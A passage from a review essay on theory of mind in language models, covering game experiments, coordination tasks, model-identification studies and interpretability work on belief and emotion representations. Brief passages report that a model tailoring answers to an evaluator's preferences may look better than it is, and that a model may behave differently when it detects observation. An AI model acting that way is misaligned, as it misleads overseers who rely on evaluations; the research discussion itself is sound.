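Poor prediction is only part of the problem. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's actual next move, the model still lost 24 points per 100 rounds. It lost 15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward, and 10 when they removed the payoff table from that prompt. The model seems to have had trouble working out the best reply from a payoff table, a skill that has little to do with understanding minds.

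The learning program did better than that by trying moves and keeping track of which ones worked well, without representing a partner's beliefs or wishes. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that a player attributes mental states to anyone. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether a model's behaviour suits its partner, not how the model achieves it.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, showed the opposite pattern from Llama 2. It chose good replies but often failed to predict the moves it was replying to. Similarly, DeepSeek and Gemini earned more in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game without predicting the employer better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 did less well at rock-paper-scissors when the partner based each move on the model's previous one, losing 91 points per 100 rounds, compared with 22 for the learning program. It also did far worse than the program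 against such a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although it predicted 89% of the partner's moves. In a third game, which rewards the two players for coordinating, it did better than the program.

In game theory, mixing moves evenly, as some of the models did, is a sound strategy against an unpredictable opponent because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that assistants mostly deal with specific people who have their own habits, and that a model preparing for the worst possible opponent fails to use what it could learn about them. Their argument seems right for a partner who has played rock fifty times in a row.

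The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the split between prediction and action the "Knowing-Doing Gap". Riemer and colleagues' evidence comes from open models released between 2023 and early 2025, so the size of the gap in current systems is uncertain.

### Choosing the same word without talking

Some games reward players for making the same choice when they can't communicate. A Schelling point is an option each player picks because it stands out and she expects it to stand out to the other player too. What stands out can depend on what each player knows about the other. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a test called the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task.

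In one of its ten scenarios, a model plays a tailor and a copy of the same model plays a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and they win only if they choose the same word. The researchers varied what the players knew about each other's jobs and told both players who knew what.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
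| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | Surgery is the only job both players know about |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It has no link to either job |

Of 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most of the others matched on it in less than half of the games where both players knew both jobs, and in about 20% to 30% of the games where only one did. When only one player knew both jobs, the mistake was usually that the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew it was playing with a tailor.

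When neither player knew the other's job, nearly every model failed unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction, and most models scored only 10% to 30% with it. Players typically chose the word for their own job. In some failed games, a model's written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the players still chose different words.

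Two players who pick at random will agree a quarter of the time, and will agree on the expected word in only one game in 16, or about 6%. Most models score better than this, but the study lacks a more important baseline, one that accounts for agreement out of habit. Two copies of a model share the same associations, so they may choose the same word without either considering the other. Varying what the players know helps somewhat, because the expected answer changes while the word list stays the same, so a model that always picks "stitches" can't succeed in all three conditions. Pairing different models, which have less in common, would be a better check, and Rocca and colleagues plan to do so.

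Gemini 3.1 Pro has a further advantage because it generated the scenarios, so its task was partly to recover its own associations between words and jobs. It also judged the reasoning of all the models, and the researchers have not yet formally checked its judgements against human ones. The claim that only frontier models succeed is based on this one model.

The scoring also treats some sensible strategies as failures. Two players who always choose the alphabetically first word will match in every game, since both see the same four words. When neither knows the other's job, this rule also produces the expected word in six of the ten scenarios. There are no human results showing which words people would choose. Each combination of model, prompt and condition has only ten games, so one game changes a score by ten percentage points.

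A model could also pass by situation tracking, without representing what anyone believes. It could keep a record of who was told what and follow the rule "choose a word that fits every job both players have been told about, and an unrelated word if there are none", which gives the expected answer in all three conditions.

### What there is to know about another model

A reference to a partner's inner state can name a belief, a wish or a feeling when the partner is a person, but it is less obvious what it would describe when the partner is a model. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, suggest that identical models can differ in "internal state, information, and objective". They also point out that a present-day model keeps no changing state between conversations, so its responses depend on the text it is given. Two copies of a model can therefore have different information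 because they were given different text.

This makes information easy to test, because a researcher can put a password in one copy's instructions, leave it out of another's, and ask a third copy which of them knows it. Goals are nearly as easy to test because the researcher can assign them, although a model may also have tendencies from its training that conflict with an assigned goal. A model's preferences can show in its choices, such as which of two essays it rates higher.

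Feelings are different because researchers disagree about whether models have any, and no accepted measurement would settle whether "the other agent is worried" is true of a model. A coder can count that sentence as an interior reference but can't score it for accuracy. The sentence may also be about a character, as in Fukui's simulations, where one model played all ten people. A coder can then check it against the story, but this doesn't show what, if anything, the model feels.

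### Advising a copy

Mukherjee and Chang tested whether a model can judge what a copy of itself needs to be told. They showed GPT-4-Turbo the Strange Stories test, asked whether a test-taker would benefit from extra instructions, and told it to write them only if necessary. They told one instance nothing about the test-taker and told another that the test-taker was its exact copy. They ran 250 trials.

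GPT-4-Turbo already scored almost perfectly on the test, so a copy of it needed no help. But when asked to advise the test-taker, GPT-4-Turbo wrote long instructions in every trial, with advice such as paying attention to context and watching for deception. The instructions averaged 2,918 characters when the model didn't know who the test-taker was and 3,049 when it knew it was advising a copy. Another instance, acting as referee, agreed that the instructions would help. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that neither the adviser nor the referee showed theory of mind towards another AI.

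That conclusion assumes that a model can't tell its copy anything useful because the copy has the same knowledge, but a model doesn't always use what it knows. In Gu and colleagues' SimpleToM experiments, GPT-4o predicted behaviour far better when reminded of its own earlier answer, so a copy can evidently benefit from text it could have written itself. Advice was useless on the Strange Stories only because the scores were already so high, and the adviser would have had to know how well it does on that test to realise this.

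The experiment also lacks a version in which the copy needs help. GPT-4-Turbo may write instructions whenever someone raises the possibility, perhaps because its training rewards being helpful. To test this, a researcher could give the adviser a fact that the copy needs and doesn't have, and in a matched version give the fact to both. A model that keeps track of its copy's information should pass the fact on only when the copy lacks it. This comparison is equivalent to a true-belief control, and without it the result is stronger evidence of a habit of over-explaining than of a mistaken view of the copy.

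### Recognising and adjusting to a particular model

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, studied "interlocutor awareness", a model's ability to work out which model it is dealing with and what that model is like. They showed each model a single response, such as a summary or a solution to a maths problem, and asked which family of models had produced it. They tested nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

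Models were best at recognising their own family, often with more than 90% accuracy. However, a model that names its own family every time will get all of those cases right. Choi and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score, partly corrects for this. It combines precision (how often the answer "GPT" is correct) with recall (how many of the GPT responses the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

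On maths problems, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for identifying their own family. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so if each model supplied the same number of responses, always answering "GPT" would give a recall of 1, a precision of 2/9 and an F1 score of 0.36, which is almost the same. Other families were also moderately good at spotting GPT. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the amount of GPT text in training data, but a tendency to guess "GPT" when unsure could also contribute.

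Exposure during training seems to help models recognise other models' responses. They identified 34% of responses from models released before their own training data ended, and 15% of those from newer models. Guessing among five families would score 20%, so they apparently couldn't recognise newer models at all.

The researchers then told models who their partner was. In one experiment, a "sender" explained how to solve a maths problem and a "solver" used the explanation. The researchers gave the sender either the solver's name or only the description "another agent". When senders knew the name, they gave weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B, more structured explanations, and those solvers' accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points. Accuracy barely rose for strong solvers or for solvers whose explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

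These gains suggest that senders adapted to the weaker solvers' abilities, but the comparison can't establish this, because any model's name might prompt a more careful explanation than "another agent" does. Telling some senders that a weak solver is a strong model would help separate these possibilities. If senders adapt to ability, those explanations should help the weak solver less than explanations written for it by name.

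In another experiment, a model answered each question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answer and once without being told. The judge then chose between the two answers. For most pairs of models, the judge more often chose the answer written with that information. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, however, it chose the informed answer only 63 times for every 100 times it chose the other.

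Choi and colleagues regard this as a risk because developers often use one model to evaluate another, and a model that adapts its answers to the evaluator's preferences may look better than it is. Neither experiment tested whether a model would make the same adjustments if it had to identify its partner itself.

### Ten agents told to think about each other

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether telling agents to consider others changes how they behave as a group. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see each other's numbers or find out how many players there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

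Agents that all reason alike do badly at making their numbers add up to a target. If ten agents all pick 6, the total is 60, and if they all then move up to 7, it is 70, which overshoots a target of 63. They could hit 63 if seven stayed at 6 and three moved to 7, but that requires them to respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona with its own job, personality and values, and 200 in which the agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do. The success rate did not differ significantly among the three conditions.

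Personas made agents more likely to settle into distinct habits, such as consistently guessing low, and the added instruction strengthened this tendency. The current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Riedl takes this predictive link as a sign of stable coordination.

Riedl also measured "synergy", the information that agents provide jointly but not separately. For two agents, X₁ and X₂, the information about an outcome Y divides into four parts:

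I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Suppose two people each toss a coin, and Y is whether the coins match. One result alone gives no information about Y, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergistic. If both people had instead seen the same coin toss, and Y were its result, all of the information would be redundant.

Groups showed synergy under all three sets of instructions, so synergy didn't depend on telling agents to think about each other. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to succeed more often. The evidence for synergy is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. Riedl's conclusion relies on results pooled across groups, which were highly significant, but on one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 0.05 level,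 fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

The instruction clearly had an effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents formed beliefs about each other. They saw only the group's feedback, which gave them almost nothing to base such beliefs on. Riedl warns against inferring human-like cognition from synergy, which also appears in much simpler systems. The instruction also made the prompt longer, and no group received a different instruction of similar length, such as "think carefully about how your last guess turned out".

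Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, and did better with personas or the added instruction than with plain instructions. Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting the target in both directions. Some agents running Qwen3 reasoned in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's feedback. Riedl describes cases in which trying to model the other agents became a trap, so this kind of reasoning can evidently use up a model's effort without producing a decision.

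Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment independently. Riedl and Rosas (2026) reuse the results in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* as an example of how to measure synergy, without running new groups.

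## How beliefs of others are represented inside a model

A model's answer, and even its written reasoning, may reveal little about how it reached that answer. Researchers who run a model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes from the prompt to predict the next word. The model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model tracks what Sally believes, these numbers should encode her belief.

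### Reading a belief with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations:

ŷ = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples without changing the language model, then test the probe on new examples.

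Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, using stories from the BigToM dataset. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as one about what is in the pitcher, and gave it two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether the story's main character believes it.

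| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on each attention head. Many heads, in all but the earliest layers, carried enough information to predict whether the statement was true, which they interpret as the model's own belief. The probe for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but it was more than 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers. On some heads, a four-way probe identified the correct row of the table.

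Noor believes the true statement about the pitcher's contents if she saw the swap, and the false one if she missed it. A linear probe can't work out her belief from separate representations of whether a statement is true and whether she saw the swap, because it would have to count truth as evidence for her belief in one case and against it in the other. If the probe succeeds, the model must already have combined the two facts. But the probe's labels would be the same if they recorded what the pitcher contained when Noor last looked, so its success doesn't show whether the model represents her belief or only what she witnessed.

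A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the pattern it picks up may have no effect on the answer. Similarly, the sound of a car's engine reveals roughly how fast the car is going, but muffling the sound won't slow the car down. To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Steering the model towards Noor's belief

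Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing activations in a chosen direction while the model answered questions about what characters like Noor believe:

new activation = old activation + α × s × θ

The direction θ comes from a probe's weights, s is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers applied the push only to the heads with the most accurate probes. They also tested a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The last column below gives the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

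| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, "Noor believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, "Noor believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, "Noor believes this and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

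Steering Mistral towards "Noor believes this" had almost no effect, although the probe that supplied the direction could decode her belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about what is true may have overwhelmed the belief signal. Steering towards "Noor believes this, and it is false" nearly doubled the share of scenarios that Mistral got right in both versions.

DeepSeek's false-belief score also rose sharply, but its score for getting both versions right barely changed. The two versions have opposite correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. Before steering, DeepSeek got exactly one version right in about 46% of scenarios, usually the true-belief one. After steering, this rose to about 61%, and the version it got right was more often the false-belief one. Steering seems mainly to have changed which answer DeepSeek tended to give,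 without making it more sensitive to what Noor saw.

Mistral's improvement is better evidence that these directions can affect how a model handles beliefs. But steering pushes activations to values that the model might never reach on its own, so it doesn't establish what normally produces the answer.

### Swapping activations between two stories

Activation patching uses activations that the model has produced. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the altered run finish.

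In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built CausalToM, a set of stories for studying how models track beliefs. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model answers "beer". If David replaces Bob in the story but the question is still about Bob, the answer is "unknown".

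Suppose a researcher copies the activations at Bob's name from the first run to the same position in the second, where David's name is. If the answer changes from "unknown" to "beer", those activations carry information that affects the answer. Repeating this for other tokens and layers shows where the information is at each stage. To find out what the information is, researchers need pairs of stories for which competing explanations predict different answers.

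Prakash and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose these models because all three were more than 80% accurate on CausalToM, both with and without sentences about who could see whom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was only 31% accurate with those sentences. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly, so the results describe how capable models succeed but don't explain why weaker ones fail.

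### How the model finds Carla's drink

The paper's proposed mechanism, called a "lookback", works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket (the "address") to a coat (the "payload") and gives the owner the other half (the "pointer"). Later, the attendant finds the coat by matching the numbers.

In the model, an attention head does the matching. It turns the pointer at a later token into a vector q (the "query") and the address at an earlier token into a vector k (the "key"), both of length d. The more closely they match, the more attention the head pays to the earlier token:

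attention ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

The attention head then copies the payload to a later token. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can label the facts first and retrieve the one it needs later.

For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the process in Llama-3-70B has four steps:

1. The model numbers things by order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and Carla character 2, the bottle is object 1 and the cup object 2, and beer is drink 1 and coffee drink 2. The numbers for characters and objects are at their own tokens in layers 20–34.
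2. It binds them together. By layers 33–38, the token "coffee" holds copies of Carla's number and the cup's number, next to the drink's own number.
3. It finds the right drink's number. The question brings the numbers for Carla and the cup to the final token, where they match the copies stored at "coffee". This first lookback retrieves "drink 2", but not yet the word.
4. It fetches the word. The final token holds "drink 2" in layers 34–52, and a second lookback in layers 52–56 uses it to retrieve "coffee".

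The best evidence for the last two steps comes from pairing this story with one in which Carla comes first and fills a cup with tea, and Bob then fills a bottle with water. The question stays the same, but the correct answer changes from "coffee" to "tea". The researchers copied the final token's activations from the new story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if it had already fetched the word.

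Doing this between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The mechanism predicts this answer because the final token in the new story holds "drink 1", which is beer in the original story. Simple word association would not easily explain the answer, because Carla and the cup have nothing to do with beer in either story.

Further experiments tested the binding. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences without changing their words, then swapped the activations at the drinks between the two versions. The answer changed to "beer", most reliably in layers 33–38. They also swapped the numbers assigned to the characters and objects. The answer again changed to "beer" when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, but it stayed the same when they let those activations update, because both halves of the ticket had changed and still matched.

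In an earlier preprint of the paper, Prakash and colleagues also located the binding information in a subspace of only 14 of the thousands of dimensions that the model has at each token.

### Adding who can see whom

Carla doesn't know what is in Bob's bottle, so if the question asks what she believes it contains, the right answer is "unknown". If the story adds "Carla can observe Bob's actions", the right answer becomes "beer". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this change with a third lookback, which uses a label for the sentence about visibility.

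They tested this by copying activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which she can't. The table shows where the copying changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

| Tokens copied | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about visibility | 10–23 |
| The question and answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

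In layers 24–31, copying either part alone didn't work, but copying both did. This makes sense if the two parts hold information that must match in these layers, because replacing only one would create a mismatch.

Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves the number of the character being observed, which would let the model look up what Bob did, but stories with only two characters can't settle this. When the researchers added a third character, object and drink, all three models could still answer if the story had no sentences about visibility, but none could do so consistently if it did. The evidence is therefore weakest for the part of the mechanism most closely tied to what someone can know.

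### A belief, or a record of who did what?

Most of this mechanism would work without any concept of belief. When nobody can see anybody else, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The sentences about visibility require only one more rule, which is to include the actions of anyone Carla can see. Other research has found that models use similar bindings to track which object goes with which property, a task that doesn't involve minds.

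The CausalToM prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or by being able to observe an action, and it instructs the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. No character is mistaken, because each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. The stories therefore test whether the model can distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which is easier to do by situation tracking than it is to handle a false belief that way.

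There is still a serious case for calling the lookback mechanism a belief representation. A representation of Carla's belief should link some content to Carla, keep it separate from what is true, and affect what the model outputs about her. The lookbacks do all three. The model answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, although its prompt states that the bottle contains beer, and changing its information about what she can see changes the answer. People presumably also infer one another's beliefs from who was present and what they could see, so if using such facts disqualified a system from representing beliefs, it would disqualify people too. The mechanism may look unlike a belief only because we are seeing its parts, and any physical system that represents beliefs has to store and retrieve them somehow.

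Situation tracking is the simpler explanation if we consider only the CausalToM results. BigToM does include false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same lookbacks there in Llama-3-70B. The model's answer switched when they copied activations between the version of a story in which a character sees a change and the version in which she misses it. But as with Noor, a record of what the character last saw predicts the same answers as her belief.

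An experiment to distinguish the two readings could build on Povinelli and Vonk's point that a belief connects many causes to many effects. Researchers would first look for activations that encode Sally's belief that the marble is in the box, using stories where she sees it go in. They would then take the corresponding activations from a story where she learns from a note that the marble is in the box, and copy them into a story where she believes it is in the basket. Finally, they would ask the model where Sally will look, what she will tell a friend and what would surprise her.

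If the model has a single representation of Sally's belief, the copied activations should change all three answers. They should not change the answers to "Where is the marble?" or "What does Anne believe?", which would show that they don't merely promote the word "box". If the model instead uses a separate rule for each combination of cause and question, the copied activations should change only some of the three answers.

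The best test of whether a model represents beliefs would use stories that never mention the belief in question. For example, Sally might see a colleague come in with a dripping umbrella and conclude that it is raining, when a sprinkler had soaked him. The lookbacks in CausalToM retrieve a word from the story, but this story needn't contain the word "rain". The model would have to construct the belief from what Sally saw and what she would infer from it. If the same activations carried this belief and affected every answer that depends on it, they would do nearly everything we expect of a belief representation. One could still call the process elaborate situation tracking, but the disagreement would then be mostly about terminology.

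### When the prompt changes

Neither group ran this experiment, but both tested whether their findings carry over to other prompts. Zhu and colleagues found a steering direction using statements about a character's belief, then applied it to two other tasks: predicting what the character would do and inferring her belief from what she did.

| Model and task | False belief, before and after | Both versions, before and after |
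|---|---|---|
| Mistral, predict the action | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
| Mistral, infer the belief from the action | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
| DeepSeek, predict the action | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| DeepSeek, infer the belief from the action | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

The direction found with beliefs therefore had some effect on predictions of behaviour, as a shared representation of belief should. However, the effects were modest, and part of the gain in false-belief scores may again come from a shift in which answer the model prefers, since Mistral's true-belief score on the second task fell from 91% to 73%. All the stories also came from BigToM, so the test varied the question more than how characters form their beliefs.

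Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, whose stories differ from those in CausalToM. The final token held the number of the correct answer in layers 33–51, almost the same layers as in CausalToM, and the model retrieved the words of the answer slightly later, after layer 59. But the information was in a significantly different subspace, so the model seems to follow similar steps for both kinds of story while storing the results differently. This is some evidence against a single, general representation of belief, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. A probe trained on one kind of story might also miss the same information in another.

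Researchers could run a simple further test by removing the rules about belief from the CausalToM prompt. They could also replace those rules with an odd one, such as "every character believes whatever Bob believes". If the same lookbacks produced the answers this rule implies, the mechanism would look more like a general way of following rules about characters than a representation of what people believe.

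### Other people's emotions in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) derives an "emotion vector" for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, averaged its activations for each one, and subtracted the average across all of them. Adding these vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour. For example, adding the "blissful" vector to descriptions of activities strengthened the model's preference for those activities, while adding the "hostile" vector weakened it.

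Those experiments concern Claude's own behaviour. To test whether the vectors also track the user's emotions, the researchers wrote messages that Claude would probably answer with a different emotion, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm reply. The vectors active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those active just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The latter also better predicted the reply's emotional tone. The activity during the user's message is therefore not simply preparation for Claude's reply.

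The model can also represent two people's emotions separately. In 16 short passages, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. At each mention, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This resembles the way Llama retrieves the drink that goes with Carla. But the researchers only read the activations in this experiment, so it doesn't show that they affect what the model writes about either person. The researchers also varied two speakers' emotions independently in dialogues, and they report distinct representations for the current speaker and the other speaker.

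Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the model keeps a representation of anyone's emotion continuously active. A probe trained to detect such a representation identified hidden emotions in test dialogues with 76% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 options. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The researchers suggest that the model may instead store information about emotions at earlier points in the text and retrieve it when needed.

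An active emotion vector doesn't always reflect what the user feels. In one test, a user writes that he took Tylenol and feels great because his pain is gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message. The user isn't terrified, because he doesn't realise he is in danger. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vector here as the model's assessment of the situation.

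### Does looking inside require behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers are too quick to match internal states with everyday mental concepts. In a typical study, researchers list conditions that beliefs are supposed to meet, such as being mostly true, fitting together, applying across topics and guiding behaviour. They then look for an internal state that meets these conditions and call it a belief. Friedman and Duede's examples concern a model's own beliefs, desires and intentions, but the argument also applies to the beliefs a model attributes to others.

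Friedman and Duede object that different mental states can meet the same conditions. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. In court, acceptance and belief can look identical, but they lead to different behavior when the stakes or the evidence change, for instance if someone asks her to bet her own savings on the client's innocence. A probe trained in one setting can't distinguish acceptance from belief.

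Labels cause a similar problem, because a probe meant to detect "true" may instead detect "widely believed by experts". Friedman and Duede also cite a truth probe trained on affirmative statements that failed on negated ones. Later work found representations of truth that generalise better, but Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether models have beliefs.

They compare this research to studying an ostrich feather in the hope of discovering flight, an example borrowed from a critique of neuroscience. They propose first studying how a model behaves in a wide range of conversations, while varying its training, prompts, tools and conversation history, then using the results to decide what to look for inside it. They accept that internal methods can produce important results, but not that those results are the largest part of the explanation.

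Interpretability researchers can reply that much of this criticism applies more to probes than to patching. Prakash and colleagues predicted that copying activations at particular layers would make the model answer "beer", which was wrong in both stories, and it did. This result goes beyond a correlation between an internal state and the right answer. Friedman and Duede doubt that even such interventions are enough, and they have a point about scope, since 80 pairs of very similar restaurant stories are little evidence of how a model represents people's beliefs in other settings.

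Behavioural evidence also has limits. Povinelli and Vonk's objection can still apply even when researchers test more situations. Prakash and colleagues argue that internal evidence is necessary because deception and persuasion can be hard or impossible to detect from a model's outputs. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

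Behavioural tests and studies of a model's activations can also guide each other. In behavioural tests, Gu and colleagues found that models usually answer correctly when asked whether Mary is aware of the mouldy chips, yet often fail to take her ignorance into account when predicting what she will do. The model may infer that Mary is unaware only when asked, or it may infer this but not use it in its prediction. A probe could test whether the activations encode her ignorance while the model predicts her behaviour. Patching in activations from a run where the question was about her awareness could then show whether supplying that information corrects the prediction.
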